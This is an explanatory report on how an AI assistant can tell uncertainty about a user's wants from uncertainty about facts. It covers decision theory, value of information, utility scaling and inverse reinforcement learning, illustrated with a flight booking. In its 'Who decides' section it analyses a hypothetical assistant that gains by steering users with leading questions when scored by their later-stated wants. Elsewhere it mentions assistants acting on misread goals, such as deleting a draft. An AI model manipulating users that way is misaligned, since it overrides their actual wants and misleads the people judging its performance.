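# Keeping uncertainty about what people want separate from uncertainty about the world

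## What is the difference between not knowing what someone wants and not knowing the facts?

An AI assistant that acts for a person needs to know what the person wants and what the relevant facts are, and it may lack either. Suppose a user with a ticket for this afternoon tells a travel assistant, a language model that can search flights and change bookings, "move me to a later flight". The assistant does not know whether "later" means this evening or tomorrow. It also does not know whether the evening flight has any seats left.

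Not knowing what "later" means is *intent uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what the person wants, including what an unclear request means. Not knowing about the seats is *world uncertainty*, or uncertainty about facts and about what the assistant's actions will lead to. A rough way to classify a doubt is to imagine that the assistant knows everything else. It could have the seat map of every flight this week and still not know which day the user has in mind, and if it learned that the user means this evening, it would still know nothing more about the seats.

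The remedies usually differ too. The assistant can *clarify* by asking the user, or *verify* by checking the booking system or some other record. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the choice with almost exactly this request. In one run, the agent learns the user's preference by asking, but then also asks for a ticket number it could have looked up, and the task stalls. In another, it retrieves the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. In the only successful run, the agent asks about the preference and looks up the rest.

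Li and colleagues also counted how often each kind of gap comes up in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Of 19,022 steps, they placed 89.1% on the world side and 10.9% on the user side. That ratio reflects customer service, where a database holds most of what the agent needs, and there is little reason to expect it when someone wants help with a wedding speech. Their rule sorts steps by who can supply the answer, so anything a customer's profile would settle counts as world-side. That presumably includes a saved preference for aisle seats, even though it is about what the person wants. The reverse can also happen, since only the user may know a fact such as when this afternoon's meeting ends. Who can supply the answer is a good clue to the kind of uncertainty, but this report defines the kinds by what the uncertainty is about.

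Wants are facts about what goes on in somebody's head, so uncertainty about them is also uncertainty about the world, but they relate to the world differently from beliefs. Philosophers often compare beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if they match the world, and desires to imperatives, which call for the world to match them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys attempts to spell out this comparison, none of which is generally accepted. A modest version is enough for the travel assistant. If it finds that the evening flight is full, it should change its plan without concluding that the user never wanted to fly this evening.

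### When the person is mistaken

A request can rest on a false belief, so learning a fact can make an assistant less sure what the user wants. Suppose the user asks for "the evening flight, because it is direct", and the timetable shows a stop in Madrid. The wording is clear and the assistant has the facts, but it is less sure what to do than before it checked. If the user cares most about flying direct, tomorrow morning's flight might suit better. If the user mainly wants to leave tonight and the direct route was a bonus, the request stands. The assistant would have missed this doubt about intent if it hadn't checked the timetable or if the user hadn't given a reason.

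In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's *actual* preferences, which show in choices and statements, from *informed* preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant information and full use of it. He calls an actual preference *mistaken* when it differs from the informed one. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. B would do nothing for him and A is what he needs, so his informed preference is for A.

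Harsanyi argues that ethics and welfare economics should go by informed preferences. This seems easy in Ron's case, because people rarely want an antibiotic for any reason except to get well, but it is harder with the flight. Harsanyi grants that an informed preference is a theoretical construct that nobody observes directly, so an assistant that acts on one is guessing how the user would react to news the user has not heard. His treatment of addiction suggests some restraint here, because it relies on the addict's considered judgement about the facts rather than an onlooker's. A travel assistant can easily get the user's judgement by mentioning the stop in Madrid and letting the user choose.

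### Ends and means

False beliefs can do this much damage because people want most of what they ask for as a means to something else. Philosophers call a desire *intrinsic* if its object matters to the person at least partly for its own sake, and *instrumental* if the person wants the thing only for what it brings. According to *Desire*, how much a rational person wants a means depends on how much they want the end and how useful the means appears to be. How useful it appears depends on the person's beliefs about the world, which can be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and intends to mix tonic with the contents of a bottle that she believes is gin but is actually petrol. Her intention fits her beliefs, and her only mistake is about what is in the bottle.

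Suppose two travellers both ask for a direct flight. One hates changing planes, and the other wants to be home by ten and assumes that a direct flight is faster. Their requests are identical, and their past bookings probably are too. If both learn that the flight through Madrid lands an hour earlier, only the traveller in a hurry will switch. An assistant that notes "prefers direct flights" for both has recorded the first traveller's taste but the second's belief about timetables, and the second entry will be wrong as soon as the timetable changes.

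Harsanyi generalises the point in his factual-assumptions model. When people form a reasoned preference between A and B, they weigh the attributes of each, some desirable in themselves and others for what they lead to. For example, someone may think the music is far better at one concert but go to another because the ticket is cheaper. How much an attribute matters depends on the person's attitudes, while whether A or B has it is a question of fact.

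Harsanyi also warns that people can come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means, a process he calls transmutation. For example, an engineering student may take up mathematics as a tool and come to enjoy it. Because people's ends can change in this way, an assistant shouldn't treat them as a fixed list. It can still usefully ask whether the user would want the direct flight if it were slower.

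### Wants and facts in a formal decision

Decision theory gives the two kinds of information separate places. A *reward function*, or utility function, scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The *expected utility* of an act A is the average score of its possible outcomes o, with each weighted by its probability if the person does A:

EU(A) = Σₒ P(o | A) · U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella scores 5, getting wet scores 0, and staying dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores were 4, 2 and 8 instead, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would be better, by 4.4 to 4.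 Leaving it would also be better, by 6 to 5, if the scores stayed at their original values and the chance of rain fell to 0.4. A change in the walker's tastes and a change in the forecast can therefore each lead to the same change of plan.

In this theory, people prefer outcomes for their own sake and acts for the outcomes they lead to. A preference between two acts therefore depends on both the person's probabilities (P) and their utilities (U).

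An assistant has a further layer of doubt, because the U that counts belongs to someone else. Let θ stand for one possible set of wants. If the user's wants carry no information about which outcome will follow, the assistant can average over both unknowns:

EU(A) = Σ_θ P(θ) · Σₒ P(o | A) · U(o; θ)

P(θ) represents uncertainty about what someone wants, and P(o | A) represents uncertainty about the world. The sum assumes that the scores for different θ share a scale, which needs justification. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, but it would make those utilities dominate the average.

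For tasks with several steps, researchers mostly use a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends this to a human and a robot that share one reward function, which only the human knows. The reward depends on a fixed parameter θ, which is separate from the changing state s. In one of the paper's examples, θ is a number for how much a person prefers paperclips to staples, while the state includes how many of each the person owns. The robot can change the number of paperclips but not θ. In this notation, intent uncertainty is not knowing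 θ, and world uncertainty is not knowing s or T. Holding θ fixed is a simplification, as Harsanyi's example of the engineering student shows.

To measure how much uncertainty there is, the standard quantity is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and an event with a 90% chance of happening has about 0.47. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what they describe, so an even split between "tonight" and "tomorrow" is one bit, and so is an even chance of a free seat. An assistant therefore can't work out from a single total whether to ask the user or search the flights. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) raises the same objection to agents that report one confidence score per step. Confidence may be low because a shop has many similar products, or because a request such as "find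 me a shirt" gives no colour or size. Matsnev has the agent report two numbers instead, one for its action and one for the request.

### Learning a reward function from people

Nobody can write out a reward function for good answers in general, so developers of language models estimate one from human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, *raters* compare outputs and pick the better one. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for a person. Developers then typically train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly raters will score an output, and train the language model to produce outputs that score well on it. Some methods skip the separate network and train on the comparisons directly. To get from choices to scores, developers commonly assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference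 in their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

A rater compares two replies, and a reply is closer to an act than to an outcome. The rater's preference therefore depends on both what the rater wants and *rater belief*, meaning what the rater takes to be true. Suppose one reply says the evening flight is direct and the other mentions the stop in Madrid. A rater who values accuracy but believes the flight is direct will choose the false reply. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score and does not represent that belief separately.

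### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning's distinction between *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty is different from the distinction between uncertainty about wants and uncertainty about facts. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as the part that no further information can remove, like the result of a fair coin toss, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information can remove. In the flight example, uncertainty about what the user wants and uncertainty about the facts can each be reducible or not. The user can say what "later" means, unless they haven't decided or have switched off their phone ten minutes before the gate closes. The booking system can settle whether there are seats, but no source available now can settle whether fog will delay the plane tonight.

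Even in machine learning, the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not fixed. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish the two by whether the uncertainty can be reduced, but caution that neither notion is absolute, since a change of context can turn one into the other. In *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023) object that the two terms conflate where uncertainty comes from with whether anyone can reduce it. For instance, variation among human annotators comes from the data, so it is usually treated as irreducible, but better guidelines might reduce it.

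*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the point with a very small example. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. The question concerns a second region, where the label equals a hidden bit. A million more training examples leave exactly one bit of uncertainty about that label, but a single observation from the second region removes it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what data one can collect. The flight request is similar, since no number of seat searches will reveal which day the user meant.

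The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are even harder to apply in conversation. In *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a chatbot facing an unclear question. Given only the conversation so far, the uncertainty is irreducible and so aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask a follow-up question, which makes the uncertainty reducible and so epistemic. They conclude that uncertainty about the user's task is strictly neither. Researchers also dispute whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be estimated separately in practice.

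Li and colleagues still use the established terms, calling uncertainty about the user "aleatoric" and uncertainty about the world "epistemic", but note that they use them only to label the source of the uncertainty. "Aleatoric" ordinarily means uncertainty that nobody can remove, whereas their agent removes its uncertainty about the user by asking a question.

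## When does it matter which of the two an assistant is unsure about?

If an assistant has to act at once and can learn nothing more, it makes no difference whether its doubts concern the user or the flights. The double sum over wants and outcomes shows why. Averaging over wants first gives each outcome a single score, Ū:

EU(A) = Σₒ P(o | A) · Ū(o), where Ū(o) = Σ_θ P(θ) · U(o; θ)

Expected utility is linear in the utility function, so only the mean of the assistant's distribution over utility functions, Ū, affects its final decision. The assistant therefore chooses as it would for a user whose utility function it knew to be Ū. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses this fact to design systems that question users before deciding on their behalf. Boutilier (2003) calls the expected utility under Ū *expected expected utility*, because it averages over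 outcomes and then over utility functions.

Wants and facts may be correlated. For example, the user may have asked for a later flight because the airline's website showed free seats this evening. A single joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of wants and facts, is still enough to handle this. Chajewska (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, argues that a person's utility for an outcome can be a random variable like any other unknown. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, go further and use the same formulas for a hidden variable that represents a shopper's preferences in one task and a patient's illness in another. On this view, an assistant needs good probabilities but doesn't need to separate those about wants from those about facts.

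### The flight case in numbers

The argument is correct for a single choice. To see what changes when the assistant can ask or look something up, suppose it gives "this evening" a probability of 0.6 and "tomorrow" 0.4. The evening flight has seats with probability 0.7, and tomorrow's always does. The assistant gets one attempt at a booking, and the results have these values:

| Booking | User wants this evening | User wants tomorrow |
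|---|---|---|
| Evening flight, seats free | 10 | 0 |
| Evening flight, full | 0 | 0 |
| Tomorrow's flight | 2 | 10 |

Booking the evening flight has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.2. Booking tomorrow's has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so the assistant should book tomorrow's flight even though the user probably wants the evening one. A single user with the averaged preferences would score the evening flight at 6, tomorrow's at 5.2 and a failed booking at 0, which gives the same two expected values.

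The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, before the cost of learning it is subtracted. For a question or lookup q with possible answers y, it is:

VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) · max_A EU(A | y) − max_A EU(A)

If the assistant asks, the user says "this evening" 60% of the time, and the assistant books a flight worth 7 on average. Otherwise the user says "tomorrow", and the assistant books a flight worth 10. If the assistant checks for seats instead, the evening flight has some 70% of the time, and the assistant books it because it is now worth 6, compared with 5.2 for tomorrow's flight. When the evening flight is full, the assistant books tomorrow's.

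| Before booking, the assistant | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 5.20 | – |
| checks the seats | 5.76 | 0.56 |
| asks the user | 8.20 | 3.00 |
| does both | 8.56 | 3.36 |

Asking is worth more than five times as much as checking, even though the entropies are almost equal, at 0.97 bits for the user's goal and 0.88 for the seats. A calculation based on the averaged user, Ū, would get the value of checking right but would wrongly put the value of asking at zero, because that user's wants are already known.

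Wants and facts can be kept separate within a single joint distribution, as they were in these calculations, so two independent distributions aren't needed. The assistant does need to represent wants and facts as distinct variables and model what each source can reveal, because here the user can settle the wants and the booking system the facts. An assistant that stores only Ū can't recover this information. Working out how a language model agent could estimate the two quantities is a harder problem.

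### What to find out first

Asking the user and checking for seats together gain less than the sum of their separate gains, 3.00 and 0.56, because each step can make the other unnecessary. If the user says "tomorrow", the assistant doesn't need to check for seats on the evening flight. If the evening flight is full, tomorrow's is the better booking whatever the user wants, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. More generally, Boutilier notes that a system can ignore a user's utilities for outcomes that cannot happen.

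The best order therefore depends on how much each question and each lookup reduces the value of the result. An assistant that asks first needs to check the seats 60% of the time, while one that checks first needs to ask 70% of the time. Suppose a question reduces the value by 0.5 and a lookup by 0.1. Asking first then yields 8.56 − 0.5 − 0.06 = 8.00, and checking first yields 8.56 − 0.1 − 0.35 = 8.11. Checking first is better whenever the reduction from a question is more than four thirds of the reduction from a lookup, which it usually will be, since people's time is worth more than a database query.

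An assistant that looks only one step ahead would wrongly ask first, because the question has a much larger immediate gain. Boutilier describes a worse failure, in which such an assistant never starts asking because no single answer would change its decision, even though two answers together would.

Even so, one-step estimates can work better than trying to reduce uncertainty for its own sake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an assistant on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. One version asked a question when it expected the answer to improve its reply enough to outweigh the burden of the exchange. The other weighed the same burden against the expected drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With a small Llama model, the first version reached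 its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The second asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The difference in correctness was tiny, so the main benefit was fewer questions.

In some runs, the simulated users could also correct a wrong answer, which made acting another way to learn what they wanted. The value-of-information version then scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections, while the entropy version scored 0.58 with 6.9. Similarly, if tickets were free to change, the travel assistant could book tomorrow's flight and let the user object. This would yield the same 8.2 as asking, and only users who wanted to fly this evening would have to reply.

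Dong and colleagues tested whether an agent asks more questions when more is at stake. In their guessing games, correctly guessing an animal was worth 1 and correctly guessing a diagnosis was worth 10, while each question carried the same penalty. Their agent kept asking about the illness for several rounds after a rule based on confidence would have stopped it. Across tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

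With a high penalty of 0.20 per question, the agent scored −0.96 using Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, asking only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty should not do worse on average than asking nothing, so the agent probably overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

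### Utilities have a free scale

The flight table assumes that 10 points mean the same in both columns. Doubling every score in the "this evening" column would not change the choices of a user who fits that column, but it would make the evening booking worth 8.4 to the assistant and tomorrow's booking worth 6.4, so the assistant would switch to the evening booking. Any multiplier above four thirds would cause the same switch.

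Probabilities of world states can't be rescaled like this because they must add up to one. They can also be checked against records. Of the evenings to which the assistant gives a 0.7 chance of seats, about 70% should have some. An error in the scale of the utilities is harder to notice because it looks like confidence about what the user wants. For example, doubling the "this evening" column affects the choice as much as raising the probability of that goal from 0.6 to 0.75.

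Boutilier concedes in a footnote that averaging over utility functions needs "calibration assumptions", and suggests that readers worried about this think of utility as money. In the 2003 paper, Boutilier addresses the problem directly and warns that decisions based on expected expected utility are sensitive to how one represents the utility function.

The simplest remedy is the *zero-one rule*, which gives the best option a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0 under every hypothesis. Boutilier's 2002 system applies it to outcomes. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, which scores the actions available in a given situation. Philosophers need a rule like this because moral theories, like the two columns of the table, have no common unit.

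The two versions lead the assistant to book different flights. Both columns already run from 0 to 10 over outcomes, so Boutilier's version leaves them unchanged and the assistant books tomorrow's flight. Lockhart's version equalizes the spread between the two possible bookings. For a user who wants to fly this evening, the evening flight is worth 7 and tomorrow's is worth 2, a spread of 5. For a user who wants to fly tomorrow, they are worth 0 and 10, a spread of 10. Lockhart's version, a respectable rule, therefore recommends the doubling of the first column that looked arbitrary, and the assistant books the evening flight.

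With only two options, Lockhart's version always chooses the one that suits the more probable goal, however little is at stake for a user with that goal. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* criticises this because a decision can plainly matter more under one theory than another. The paper also proves that any rule of this kind, which rescales afresh for each situation, can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the assistant's choice. Suppose the assistant could also cancel the trip, which is worth −1 to a user who wants to fly this evening and 0 to one who wants to fly tomorrow. The first column's spread is now 8, its multiplier falls to 1.25, and the assistant goes back to choosing tomorrow's flight.

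A rule can avoid these problems by fixing the scale once, across all the situations the decision-maker might face. It then needs a weighting over every possible option, and the paper suggests using the decision-maker's most basic prior probabilities. The paper acknowledges that this would be hard to apply but defends it as a standard of correctness. Such a standard is little help to an assistant that has to make a booking.

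The zero-one rule also fails when the scale is fixed once, because it uses only the extremes of each theory. In the paper's example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under the zero-one rule, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so her 1% confidence is enough to rule out lying. An assistant could make the same mistake if it faintly suspected that the user had an unbreakable rule against some airline.

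The paper argues for equalising the *variance* of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their mean, so that equally probable theories have equal influence. In one argument, a theory's influence is the distance between its scores and those of a theory that is indifferent between all options. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance, though another measure of distance leads back to the zero-one rule. A second argument, based on voting power, also supports equalising variance.

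*intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, checks five methods against four conditions, and only the zero-one rule meets them all. The variance method fails two, including the condition that adding a copy of an option should not affect the result. For example, if a booking site lists one flight under two airlines' codes, the duplicate can change the scale.

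Equal influence is also an odd goal for an assistant with one user. There is no need to be fair to the hypotheses "this evening" and "tomorrow", and if one goal matters much more to the user, the assistant should give it more weight. Measuring the stakes in money seems better here than applying any statistical rule, because the same person would be paying in either case. The assistant can estimate how much this user would pay to avoid the wrong flight under each hypothesis. This works less well for comparing a rich user with a poor one, or when the assistant is unsure how much the user cares about money.

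Asking the user avoids part of the difficulty, because once the user has answered, the assistant compares bookings within one column, where the scale has no effect. The scale still affects whether asking is worth the trouble. Doubling the first column raises the value of asking from 3.0 to 4.0 and the value of checking the seats from 0.56 to 1.92.

### Who decides, and what an assistant may change

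Even with a perfect scale, an assistant should treat what users say about their wants differently from what they say about the world. Boutilier models each answer as evidence with some chance of being wrong. Suppose past bookings make the assistant 95% sure that a user wants to fly tomorrow, and it assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. If the user then says "this evening", the assistant is still 68% sure of "tomorrow" by Bayes' rule, and given the values in the table, it would book tomorrow's flight.

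That would be sensible reasoning about an unreliable seat display, but the user's reply is an instruction as well as evidence. Within broad limits, people are entitled to choose their own flights, though they have no authority over whether seats exist. If the user insists that the evening flight has room and the booking system shows none, the assistant should believe the booking system. If it doubts that the user means this evening, it can ask again or mention a fact the user may have missed, and then do what the user says. Work on assistance games raises the related question of when a machine should defer to a human who can switch it off.

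A designer could try to represent this authority in the utilities by adding a value for having the user's instructions followed. The model would still have to identify which of its unknowns the user has the authority to settle.

Unlike a fact about the world, what a user wants can also change because of how an assistant asks about it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, setting aside the burden of asking, an answer cannot lower the expected value of the best choice, provided the question doesn't change the utility of any action. Boutilier likewise assumes that the user's utility function stays fixed. Real questions may not meet this condition because they can be leading, as in "Tomorrow's flight is much quieter, shall I book that one?"

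Suppose this persuades every user who wanted to leave this evening. An assistant that scores itself by what users say they want afterwards can then expect 10 from booking tomorrow's flight. The most it could expect from honestly asking and checking was 8.56, so it has a reason to prefer persuasion. The result is worth 5.2 when scored by what users wanted at the start, the same as booking tomorrow's flight without asking.

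An assistant that persuades the airline to release a seat the user wants is providing ordinary good service. It usually shouldn't try to change what the user wants to fit the available flights, although people rightly change their minds when they learn something relevant, such as that the evening flight stops in Madrid.

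## Can wants and beliefs be told apart from behaviour alone?

An assistant that cannot ask has to work from what a person does. A walker who takes an umbrella may expect rain, or may just hate getting wet. In the earlier example, the walker put the chance of rain at 0.6 and scored getting wet at 0, which made taking the umbrella worth 5 and leaving it worth 4. A second walker puts the chance of rain at only 0.4 but scores getting wet at −5. For this walker, leaving the umbrella is also worth 4, since 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 10 = 4. The two walkers will act alike on every such morning, and if they sometimes make mistakes, they will probably make them equally often.

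The two walkers act differently when the forecast changes. If both hear and trust a forecast of 45%, leaving the umbrella is worth 5.5 to the first walker, who goes without it, and 3.25 to the second, who takes it. An assistant that had mistaken one walker for the other would make the wrong choice about packing the umbrella. A quantity is *identifiable* from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. The walkers' wants and beliefs are not identifiable from the mornings when they took the umbrella.

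### Bets and state-dependent utility

The problem is older than machine learning. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility function, represents them as maximising expected utility. This seems to recover beliefs from choices, but it relies on a convention that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world. If its worth can vary, the person has a *state-dependent utility*, and the value of an act is:

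EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) · U(A(s), s)

Here A(s) is the outcome of act A in state s. Choices depend only on the products of P and U, so an observer can raise one and lower the other in proportion without changing any predicted choice.

For example, suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and values money twice as much if it rains. Another thinks the chance is two-thirds and values money equally whether or not it rains. Both give money in rain twice the weight of money in the dry, so each would accept a bet that wins £1 if it rains and loses up to £2 if it doesn't. They accept and refuse the same bets. The first person also obeys all of Savage's axioms, so the theorem assigns them a two-thirds probability of rain, even though they believe it is 50%.

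Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage. In his example, a man's wife faces an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. The man would rather win $100 if she lives than win it on the toss of a fair coin, because money would mean little to him without her. Someone who inferred his beliefs from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but he would live with it until something better came along.

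*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) proposes using a second kind of data, which is what the person would prefer if the states had certain stated probabilities. If these hypothetical preferences are consistent with the actual ones, the two sets together determine the person's beliefs. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal hypothetical preferences, so in practice the method requires asking people about them.

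### More unknowns than observations

Choices made over time raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that study it. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice, while machine learning researchers call theirs *inverse reinforcement learning* because it works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Both fields use the Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities here represent what the person expects each action to lead to.

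A complete record of behaviour gives the probability of each action in each state. In each state these probabilities sum to one, so the record fixes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns as:

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

The three terms are for the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs. With 10 states and 4 actions, behaviour gives 30 numbers to determine 431 unknowns. This slightly overcounts the beliefs. A person's probabilities for the next state must sum to one, so only 360 of the 400 beliefs are free, which leaves 391 unknowns. Beliefs account for nearly all of the gap between the unknowns and the numbers available.

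Even an observer who knew all the beliefs and the discount factor could not recover the rewards. The count above treats the reward for one action in each state as already known. Without that assumption, there are 40 rewards to find across the 10 states, from only 30 numbers. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) covers the case of a person who chooses better actions more often but not always. It shows that an observer can pick any value for being in each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour.

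One way to move between reward functions that fit equally well is to choose any function h of the state and set:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The change shifts reward from one moment to another. Suppose a traveller gets a reward of 10 for being home by ten and nothing for the flight itself, and only the direct flight arrives in time. With γ = 0.9, boarding it is worth 9. If h is 10 for being home by ten and 0 everywhere else, that reward disappears and boarding the direct flight earns 9 immediately. Under this timetable, both reward functions predict the same choices.

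If the airline then changes its timetable so that only the flight through Madrid lands before ten, the first reward function predicts that the traveller will switch, and the second, r′, predicts another direct flight. The formula for r′ contains the old timetable, T, so it mixes a fact about the world into the traveller's supposed wants, much like the earlier note "prefers direct flights".

Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward function that fits the old behaviour. An assistant that needs only those predictions doesn't have to determine which reward function is correct.

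### Can simplicity pick out the right explanation?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the usual scientific practice of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data will not separate what people want from the ways in which they fall short of getting it. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all of the person's rationality and irrationality, including the effects of false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the person's complete behaviour π when p(R) = π.

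Every reward function R fits every behaviour π, because the planner p can ignore R and always produce π. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and show that some of these absurd pairs of planner and reward function are also simple, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. For any pair that fits, applying p to R yields π and takes very little extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. But one can also build several absurd pairs from π with very little extra code, so these are about as simple as any that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. In another, the person wants only to do, at each moment, exactly what they are doing.

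The most troubling pair is the correct planner and reward function with the signs of both flipped. It describes a person who wants the opposite of what the real person wants and is systematically bad at getting it. This description predicts the same behaviour and is only a few symbols longer than the correct one. An assistant that accepted it would work against its user at every step.

In their poker example, Alice holds a full house that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but each explains the call when paired with a suitable belief.

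Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This step is open to doubt, because the behaviour is complex as well. If people's wants and habits of thought produce their behaviour, describing those wants and habits might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The argument might also count against preferring simple laws in physics, a preference that has served physicists well, because one could likewise "explain" the history of the universe with a law that simply lists everything that happens.

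The comparison with physics is limited, because the universe seems to contain laws, but it is far from clear that a brain contains a separate reward function. The objection also does not rule out the reversed pair. A gap of a few symbols is too small to rely on, because it can depend on the programming language. Ruling out that pair requires an assumption like "people are better than chance at getting what they want". Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims *normative assumptions*, and stress that observation alone cannot supply them. They note that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, and conclude that people must share such assumptions.

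In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much could be learned from weak assumptions. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time, but an assistant using a model that explains everything by impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

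Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents, some of them overconfident or short-sighted, plan in small navigation tasks. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar tasks, and either that it is close to optimal or that its rewards in some tasks are known. Learning the agent's bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

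### Assumptions that restore identification

Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so researchers can estimate those beliefs from records of what happened. If they also know the discount factor and the reward for one action in each state, the example with 10 states has 30 unknown rewards and 30 observations, just enough to work out the rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction that assumed a reward of zero for stopping. They warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit behaviour perfectly while its rewards and predictions are false.

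Assuming that people's beliefs are accurate is even riskier for an assistant, because it will then interpret every mistake as a preference. It will take a walker who overestimates the chance of rain for one who hates getting wet. It can misread raters in the same way when they see only part of what an AI system did.

A researcher who knows the reward can instead infer the beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025). It assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so researchers can use the choice of where to serve to infer how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. The researchers still had to restrict the form the beliefs could take, and few requests to an assistant have a goal as clear as winning a game.

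Observing how someone with the same wants behaves in a second environment also helps. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or in some cases under two different discount factors, determines the rewards up to a constant that has no effect on choices. With 10 states and 4 actions, each environment leaves 10 state values unknown, and comparing behaviour in the two gives 40 equations for these 20 unknowns. The environments must differ enough for the equations to have only one solution, apart from the constant. If they are nearly alike, small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

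The new timetable is a second environment of this kind. A traveller who switches to the flight through Madrid shows that they had chosen the direct flight to get home early. But the proof assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that the person plans with them. A traveller who hasn't heard about the new timetable will book the direct flight again, and the method will mistake this for a preference for direct flights.

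The theorem doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that watching a person in more environments may not help. Cao and colleagues fix in advance how the person turns wants into actions, while Armstrong and Mindermann leave that open, so the person could be irrational in a different way in each environment.

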